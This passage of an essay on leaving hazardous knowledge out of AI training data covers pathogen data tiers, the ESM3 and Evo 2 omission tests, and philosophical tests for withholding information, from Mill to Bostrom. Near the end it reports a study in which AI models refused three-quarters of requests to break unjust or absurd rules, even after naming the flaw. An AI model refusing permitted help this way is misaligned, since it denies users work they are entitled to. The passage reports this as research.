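Data controls could also make it safer to publish other models. If people can't get the data needed to retrain an open-weight model for harmful uses, its developer needs fewer safeguards. But this works only for data that has never been public.

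A developer can instead control access to a finished biology model. In January 2026 the nonprofit NTI proposed four risk levels for such models, with stricter checks on users of higher-risk models, according to Turner's *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). Turner, of the University of Virginia, doubts that academics will adopt this system, because universities reward them for releasing open software and would give them little credit for running a restricted service.

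### Who would decide?

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and committees would check those classifications by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal for the scientists. The group considers NIH unsuitable as the permanent regulator because it funds so much of the research, though NIH could issue a first version of the rules if Congress doesn't act.

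The group criticizes earlier US policies for asking scientists what they could "reasonably anticipate", a standard that different people apply differently. The data levels currently have the same problem because they cover data "reasonably anticipated" to give a model certain abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the board to replace this wording with exact lists of virus families, kinds of data and quantities.

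They also want the rules to cover privately funded scientists, unlike the July policy. This would close an obvious gap but cause legal trouble in the United States. An agency can attach conditions to a grant fairly easily, but a law that stops a private laboratory from publishing its own findings looks like a prior restraint. The proposal would also depart from NSDD-189, although the rules would be public and scientists could challenge decisions.

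Other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or researchers could release the same kinds of data elsewhere. Pannu is hopeful because pandemic viruses make poor weapons for governments, which couldn't easily protect their own people from them. She thinks China has as much reason as the United States to prevent a pandemic.

### Would the limits have slowed the COVID-19 response?

Turner's *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the framework but tests it against the events of early 2020. Scientists publicly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus's spike protein attaches to human cells. Turner thinks much of this functional data might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the WHO declared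 a pandemic in March.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly during an outbreak has large public-health benefits. Turner replies that somebody would have had to apply the exception in January 2020, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread and the expert panel might not yet have met.

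Only 61 days passed between the release of the genome and the WHO's declaration of a pandemic on March 11. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data. At that speed, a vaccine designer who applied on January 10 could still have been waiting when the pandemic was declared. The group proposes guaranteed deadlines to prevent this but doesn't specify how many days they would allow.

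The genome is an easier case than the functional studies. It would probably have been BDL-1 data, which scientists could have obtained by registering. That would have been a small burden, since many laboratories already had to register with GISAID, a database they used for coronavirus genomes.

Pannu's account of the vaccines partly answers Turner. She says the computational design was very fast, and that clinical trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. A delay of a few days in getting functional data might therefore have mattered little if other steps could continue in the meantime. But a delay in choosing a vaccine candidate would also have delayed the start of the trials.

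Her account also shows a weakness in the exception. She explains that designers knew to target the spike protein because of years of research on the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak. That outbreak was long over by January 2020, so new functional data on the older virus could have been restricted then. An exception that covered only the virus causing the current outbreak wouldn't have released it. The *Science* article, as Turner quotes it, refers more broadly to "relevant data", which could include data on close relatives.

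Turner wants an exception that works quickly and doesn't depend on committees. The restrictions could lift automatically when a health authority reports a cluster of cases, and the board could restore them if the alarm proves false. But the board couldn't recall data that people had already downloaded. Laboratories study a virus most intensively during an outbreak, so a fast exception would permanently release some of the most informative data on dangerous viruses.

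### What ESM3 and Evo 2 could no longer do

The case for controlling data depends on whether a model needs it. Pannu says this was uncertain before developers tried leaving data out, because a model that had learned the general rules of biology might have worked out the missing information by itself.

Bloomfield and colleagues cite two tests. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus tasks after its developers removed viral proteins from the training data. The Evo 2 team removed the genomes of viruses that infect people and other organisms with complex cells, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Their model was poor at predicting how changes in human viruses affect their fitness, roughly how well they function and reproduce. Pannu, who took part in the Evo 2 work, says the model did much better in other areas of biology.

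Some of Pannu's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people and measured its perplexity on similar sequences it had not seen. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sequence:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log p(x<sub>t</sub>)]

Here n is the number of letters and p(x<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the model gave to the letter that came next. DNA has four letters, so a model that gives each one equal probability has a perplexity of 4. A model that always gives the right letter a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1. The extra training lowered Evo 2's perplexity on human viruses and made it better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape the immune system.

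These results suggest that omission worked and that someone with the data could partly undo it. They don't establish that any of the models could design a working human virus. Predicting a sequence is easier than inventing one that survives in a cell, and a person would still have to make and test the design. The omission also made the models less useful for studying how human viruses might evade a vaccine, because they understand those viruses poorly.

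The framework wouldn't have stopped the retraining of Evo 2 either, because the genomes of many human viruses are already public. It would become more useful as new data accumulated. If the relevant data doubled every year, today's data would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. Pannu expects rapid growth because governments and foundations are investing heavily in biological data for AI. But the older data might already be enough for some dangerous abilities, however much new data governments controlled.

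### Can models infer function from open sequences?

The data levels are based on the assumption that models need functional data to learn the most dangerous things. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that cells and bodies are so complex that a genetic sequence alone reveals little about how a virus spreads or how severe a disease it causes. Pannu describes sequences as observations and thinks models will need results from experiments that change one thing at a time to learn cause and effect. If they are right, governments can leave most sequences open, or nearly so, and restrict only a small amount of functional data.

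The ESM3 and Evo 2 tests provide little direct support for this assumption. The models' developers removed protein data and genomes, which mostly belong to BDL-1, the lowest restricted level. Neither test measured what a model loses without the functional data at BDL-3 and BDL-4, where the controls would be strictest.

The retraining of Evo 2 even counts somewhat against the assumption. It used viral sequences, yet the model improved at predicting immune escape, a property BDL-3 is meant to protect. This is plausible because the viruses scientists collect are the ones that survived, so their sequences contain indirect evidence of which changes a virus can tolerate. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the framework would need revision if models can generalize well enough from such data.

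Sequences may still be less informative about variants that don't exist in nature. A model trained only on natural viruses might predict their likely mutations but miss an unusual change that makes a virus far more dangerous. Researchers could test this by comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without functional data, preferably on viruses that can't harm people. If the models did equally well, stricter control of sequences would be the obvious alternative. But Pannu puts the public collections of raw sequences at more than 40 petabytes, and anyone can already copy them.

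## A test for when omission is justified

A developer can follow every law and biosecurity policy and still leave too much or too little out of a model's training data. Philosophers have long argued about when a society may restrict dangerous speech or knowledge. They weren't writing about training data, but a developer could use their arguments to build most of a test for when omission is justified.

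### Mobs and poisons

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defense of free expression, accepts that circumstances can make it right to punish someone for expressing an opinion. Mill thought anyone should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. But he thought the law could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, where the words become a "positive instigation to some mischievous act". This limit covers few hazardous facts, since a list of reaction steps doesn't urge anyone to do anything.

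Mill reasoned that the state would be right to ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also need poison for innocent purposes, and a ban would affect them too. He thought such a ban infringes the liberty of the buyer, not the seller. By the same reasoning, a reader who can't get an answer from a model has a stronger complaint than the developer.

Mill looked for milder measures. He accepted warning labels, because no buyer could want not to know that a substance is poisonous. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because it would always add expense and sometimes make the poison impossible to get. He preferred a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would provide evidence against a poisoner while barely hindering honest buyers.

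The developer of a closed model can keep a similar register by checking identities and logging requests. This register would be more intrusive than Mill's, because a log of someone's medical questions can reveal their illnesses. Nobody can keep such a register for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

### Reasons and means

In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*, Scanlon (1972) imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers how anyone can make nerve gas at home from common ingredients. Scanlon thought the law could clearly stop the inventor from handing out or broadcasting the recipe, but must allow people to argue for terrible acts.

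Scanlon explained the difference with what he called the Millian Principle. It says that a government may not justify restricting expression by pointing to either of these harms:

- The expression gives people false beliefs.
- People commit harmful acts because the expression convinced them that the acts were worth committing.

He argued that citizens can accept a government's authority and still regard themselves as autonomous only if they decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on. A government that hides an argument because people might find it convincing takes that decision away from them.

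Someone who attacks a city because a pamphlet argued for it has considered the pamphlet's reasons and accepted them, so the attack is that person's own decision. A recipe for nerve gas gives a new ability, not reasons, to someone who may have decided to kill long before reading it. Without the recipe, people can still think and argue about whether such an attack could ever be right.

Some information gives people both a reason to do something and the means to do it. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* give the example of an adviser who tells a robber about a bank's lax security. The information gives the robber a reason to choose that bank and also helps the robber get in. A description of a software flaw does the same for an attacker, but it also gives the software's owner a reason to fix the flaw.

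Scanlon was writing about governments, and he argued only that they may restrict speech that provides the means to do harm, not that they always should. His inventor's recipe was also new, so stopping the inventor from sharing it would have kept it from everyone else. A published recipe is still available elsewhere if a model leaves it out.

The principle is still useful to a developer because it concerns the reason for a restriction. Suppose a filter removes a book about the history of a chemical attack. The developer could defend this if the book gave working instructions for making the chemical, but not if the only worry was that readers might sympathize with the attackers. An auditor can't tell which reason applied unless the developer records it.

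### What judges keep from juries

A judge may withhold true information from jurors, such as a defendant's past crimes, because they would give it too much weight. Alvin Goldman called this "epistemic paternalism" in a 1991 article and defended some forms of it, as Pritchard (2013) explains in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*. According to Joshi (2025) in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Goldman started from the natural rule that anyone who controls the evidence on a question should share all of it that they can with little effort or expense. He allowed exceptions when withholding evidence leaves people with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Pritchard thinks other benefits matter too, such as gaining knowledge and not just beliefs that happen to be true.

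Goldman's argument doesn't justify leaving weapons instructions out of a model, because developers who do that fear that readers will learn something true and use it, not that they will form false beliefs. The argument better fits filters that remove spam or misleading health claims. A government could also use it to justify withholding an embarrassing historical record, by saying the record would only confuse the public.

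Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, describes Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's condition that those who withhold information must show that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives. Goldman also wanted them to be experts. Croce replies that expertise is not enough, because knowing a subject differs from knowing how withholding part of it will affect other people's thinking. In *The Censor's Burden*, Joshi argues that even knowing whether a disputed claim is true isn't enough to justify censoring discussion of it.

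### Kinds of hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all a capable person needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known facts is especially useful for causing harm.

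Filtering works best on data hazards such as blueprints, which a developer can find and remove. Ideas are harder to filter because they may appear in thousands of harmless texts, or a model may work them out for itself. Attention hazards are one reason to withhold a fact even when it is already public. An attacker has to search through many possible methods, and a model that recommends one saves that work even if every method is in print. But Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression can also draw attention, as when the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that then became a bestseller.

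Bostrom doesn't weigh these harms against the benefits of information, but the philosopher Philip Kitcher does in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), arguing that other values can outweigh free inquiry. He was mainly concerned with research on whether disadvantaged groups have lower natural abilities. He argued that people in a prejudiced society will overrate weak evidence against such groups, so scientists may have a duty not to do the research. But he opposed a legal ban, partly because it would make the research look like a suppressed truth.

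Kitcher worried about harm that comes from what people would believe, and Scanlon says a government may not use that kind of harm to justify a restriction. The two positions are compatible because Kitcher was advising scientists on what to study, while Scanlon was setting limits on governments. A developer is private, like Kitcher's scientists, but its filter affects what millions of other people can learn, so in that respect it is closer to Scanlon's government. A test for omission should therefore follow Scanlon and count only the harm that people do with the means a text gives them.

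### Six questions

| Question | Main source |
|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | Scanlon's nerve gas; Bostrom's kinds of hazard |
| How much does omission reduce it? | RAND's review of maps; Bostrom on attention |
| How much legitimate use is lost? | Mill on poisons; Kitcher on weighing inquiry against harm |
| Would a milder measure do? | Mill's register; the human-rights treaties |
| Who decided, and can people contest it? | Croce and Ahlstrom-Vij; the Corson panel |
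| Can the developer reverse it? | UNESCO's recommendation; the outbreak exception in the data-level proposal |

A developer that withholds public knowledge from a model should have to show that the omission is justified. The harm the omission is meant to prevent must be severe, meaning many deaths or comparable damage. The omission must also reduce that harm enough to justify the loss of legitimate uses. If it doesn't reduce the harm at all, it isn't justified, however severe the harm.

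The developer should also compare omission with the best milder measure, not with doing nothing:

net benefit = (H<sub>o</sub> − H<sub>m</sub>) − (C<sub>o</sub> − C<sub>m</sub>)

H<sub>o</sub> is the harm that omission prevents, and H<sub>m</sub> is the harm that the milder measure prevents. C<sub>o</sub> and C<sub>m</sub> are the losses that omission and the milder measure, respectively, cause to legitimate users, measured on the same scale.

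Suppose that leaving some facts out of a model would prevent 60 deaths over a decade. If the model is closed and a classifier around it would prevent 54 of them, omission prevents only 6 more. If the company instead publishes the weights, people can remove the classifier, so it might prevent only 3, and omission would prevent 57 more. Omission harms students equally in both cases, but its added benefit is over nine times as large for the open-weight model.

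The developer makes all these estimates itself and has reasons to err in its own favor. The last two questions are a check on this. Outsiders should be able to challenge the estimates, and the developer should be able to undo the omission if those estimates turn out to be wrong.

The results for five cases are:

| Material | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a chemical weapon | Omission acceptable if the filter is precise | Omit |
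| Data on what makes a virus spread | Allow vetted users | Omit the most hazardous data |
| Exploit-writing examples | Include, with safeguards | Usually include |
| Textbook virology | Include | Include |
| Politically embarrassing historical event | Include | Include |

### Instructions for a chemical weapon

One example is omitting complete instructions for making a nerve agent while keeping papers on pesticides, antidotes and detection. The instructions could cause severe harm. Omitting them may not reduce that harm much, since Gupta and colleagues found that models gave no material advantage over a search engine for chemical plans. But hardly anyone has a legitimate use for complete instructions, and the few laboratories that do have better sources than a chatbot. Even a small benefit would therefore make the omission worthwhile.

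For a closed model, a classifier would achieve most of the same effect as omission. For an open-weight model, no milder measure than omission is likely to last. The decision to omit is also fairly easy to contest, because a developer can base it on the public lists of controlled chemicals in the treaty banning chemical weapons. A chemist can then point out that a removed paper has nothing to do with those lists. Reversing the omission would rarely matter, and a laboratory that needed the text could paste it into a prompt.

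This reasoning doesn't justify a crude filter. If a filter removed twenty toxicology papers for every set of instructions, doctors would lose useful knowledge in return for an uncertain benefit. In that case, a closed model's developer should rely on its classifier instead, and an open-weight model's developer should improve the filter.

### Data on what makes a virus spread

The potential harm is greatest with specialized biology models, because a pandemic could kill millions. Tests of ESM3 and Evo 2 suggest that omission works, but that further training can partly undo it. People who use these models are also more likely than chatbot users to know how to do this training. Omission should therefore work much better for new, unpublished data than for data already online.

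Omission would also hurt legitimate users, because vaccine designers and the scientists who watch for dangerous strains need this information. For a closed model, giving access only to vetted users is less restrictive and keeps most of the benefit. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest storing summaries computed from the genetic sequences, instead of the sequences themselves, wherever the summaries are enough for the research. Neither measure protects data that a model has already learned once its weights are published, so developers should leave the most hazardous data out of an open-weight model's training.

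One company shouldn't decide alone where that line falls. Bloomfield and colleagues present their categories as hypotheses and call for experiments on what each kind of data adds to a model. Their proposed board would let scientists appeal. The decision must be quickly reversible, because an outbreak can create an urgent need for the withheld data within days. A developer could keep a second version of the model, trained on the withheld data and stored securely, and give vaccine laboratories access when an outbreak begins.

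### Exploit-writing examples

An exploit is a program or technique that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The damage ranges from a defaced website to a hospital that can't treat patients, so only some exploits meet the severity standard. Omission also seems to achieve little, since Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking without the security data.

Defenders use exploits to check whether a flaw is real and whether a repair works. For a closed model, the developer can watch for attacks, limit the strongest abilities to vetted users, and give software makers early access. Anthropic did the last two with Claude Mythos Preview. These measures leave little reason to omit examples of exploits.

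Omission is easier to justify for open-weight models, because milder measures don't last. Moonshot handled accountability well. It announced the omission and published the effect on the model's hacking score, so outsiders had evidence they could use to dispute the decision. It could also restore the examples relatively easily, because it had left them out of later training, not pretraining. But a loss of 9.5 points on a test of attacks is weak evidence of prevented harm, and nobody has measured the loss to defenders. Until someone does, a developer should usually include ordinary examples and consider omitting only those aimed at systems whose failure could kill people, such as hospital equipment or power grids.

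### Textbook virology

Textbook virology covers what viruses are, how they enter cells and copy themselves, and how vaccines work. A weapon maker would need some of this knowledge, but so would every medical student. Bostrom would probably class any danger in it as an idea hazard, which is hard to remove because the same ideas appear throughout medicine.

Omitting basic virology might reduce harm a little, because a model that doesn't understand viruses would also be worse at explaining dangerous experiments. But a novice can learn the basics from a library book, and a model's advantage over the book is mostly in later steps. The loss to patients, nurses and teachers would be large. A developer can instead leave out a small set of detailed methods and keep the textbook material.

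Omitting basic biology would be hard to reverse, because a model uses it to interpret more advanced texts, and restoring it might mean repeating much of the training. The omission fails the test for both closed and open-weight models, even with a disclosure or appeals process.

### A politically embarrassing historical event

Suppose a government killed hundreds of protesters decades ago and wants to withhold this information from AI models. Officials say it could cause riots. Riots can do severe harm, but these would result from people learning what happened and deciding to act, so they don't count under Scanlon's principle. An account of the killings doesn't give anyone the means to do anything. The omission therefore wouldn't reduce any harm that counts under the test.

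The officials could instead cite Mill's corn dealer and say that the account is an instigation. But Mill's exception covers words spoken to a mob at a particular moment, so it doesn't justify a permanent gap in what everyone can learn. Or they could claim, in Goldman's terms, that the record misleads people. They would then have to show that the public is highly likely to understand its history better without the record, even though they could take the milder step of publishing their evidence beside it.

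The loss falls on voters, historians and the victims' families, and the government has an obvious interest in the decision. People can't contest the omission of an event they have never heard of, so the omission is hard to reverse in practice, even if adding the documents would be easy. Users of an open-weight model are slightly better off, because someone who has the records can train the model on them and share the result, but the omission is unjustified in both open-weight and closed models.

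The case is harder if the archive includes the current addresses of witnesses, which would help someone find and kill them. The addresses are a means of harm, and the developer can remove them without removing the account of the event.

### From weapons to politics

Critics of omission worry that a company that builds a filter for information about nerve agents will later use it on political content. Mill made a similar point about crime prevention. He thought governments could abuse it more easily than punishment, because officials can truthfully describe almost any freedom as making some crime easier.

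An experiment on refusals suggests how broadly AI models can apply caution. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, wrote software that generated 1,290 requests for help breaking rules, such as a housing policy that discriminated against families, and gave them to 18 configurations of AI models. When the rule was unjust, absurd or otherwise didn't deserve obedience, the models refused 75.4% of the time. They often identified what was wrong with the rule and still refused. The experiment doesn't show that training against weapons requests caused this. Users can at least see when a model refuses to help, but they would have more trouble noticing a filter that was too broad in the same way.

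The test limits the expansion of omission by requiring severe harm and excluding harm that comes from persuasion. Distinguishing reasons from means isn't enough by itself, because a dissident may badly need some means, such as instructions for getting around a state firewall. The test doesn't justify omitting those instructions, because reading a blocked newspaper doesn't cause mass death, though a hostile government could call the instructions a tool for terrorists.

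This test can't restrain a government that ignores it. China's training-data rules list both terrorism and damage to the country's honor as prohibited content. A developer can make it easier to see when filtering expands to new subjects by keeping weapons filters separate from other content rules, publishing the filtered categories, and requiring a new public justification for each addition. The objection still has some force because the same software can remove any subject.

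### Do defenders lose more?

A defender has to protect every part of a system, while an attacker needs only one weakness. Defenders may also use models far more often. If so, an omission that hinders both could leave everyone less safe, just as silence about bad locks would have hurt householders more than thieves.

The objection holds for most exploit-writing examples, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. It fails for nerve-agent instructions, because a doctor treating a poisoned patient needs to know the symptoms and the antidote, not how to make the poison. Virus data falls between these cases, since the measurements that help a vaccine designer could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

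Defenders can put withheld papers into a prompt or use a restricted database to recover some of what they lose. This is easier for a vaccine company than for a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains free software. A developer that counts restricted access as an answer to the objection should check that these smaller defenders can get that access.

### A model that doesn't know what it lacks

In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) distinguish three kinds of system: one that never knew something or has forgotten it completely, one that has forgotten it imperfectly, and one that knows it but doesn't act on it. They call never knowing the strongest form of ignorance and say it may be what people deserve when they want their own data removed. For public knowledge, this form of ignorance is a problem because a model that never learned about some research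 can't warn a user that the research exists.

The gap can also affect answers on other subjects. Joshi uses the term "epistemic spillovers" for such effects in people, who draw on evidence from one area when they reason about another. A model might have the same problem. Suppose a farmworker asks whether bird flu could start to spread among mammals. A model that lacks the relevant studies might give a reassuring answer without any sign that something is missing.

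The best reply is to label the gap, as Mill proposed labeling poisons. A reader can hardly wish not to know that a model has a gap, just as a buyer can't wish not to know that a bottle contains poison. The developer could also train the model on short summaries that give the omitted papers' main findings without the methods, with a note that the developer withheld the rest. The US biosecurity board recommended much the same for the H5N1 papers in 2011. The model could then warn the farmworker without explaining how to alter the virus.

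Such a label creates little attention hazard if it names only broad subjects. Its larger weaknesses are that people who adapt an open-weight model may train the warning away, and that it covers only the gaps the developer intended. It would not cover the article on lung transplants that a filter removed by mistake. To correct such errors, the developer would have to sample what the filter removed and restore the harmless documents before training.

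### One careless developer

Even if ten companies agree that a set of facts is too dangerous for open-weight models, one could still include them. If each company independently has a 10% chance of including the facts, the chance that all ten leave them out is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. That chance falls as more companies become able to build strong models.

Restraint can still help at first. The careless company may take a year to release its model, which could leave time to improve vaccines or the screening of DNA orders. Its model may also be worse at explaining the facts.

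Omission loses most of its benefit once a freely available model gives equally good help, because attackers will look for that model. Most students and nurses will keep using the one they already have, so omission would then deprive mainly honest users. At that point, other developers should usually restore the facts in their next models, though they could keep leaving out material that almost nobody needs, such as complete nerve-agent instructions. A developer that omits anything should set a date for reviewing the decision and check which rival models have appeared since.
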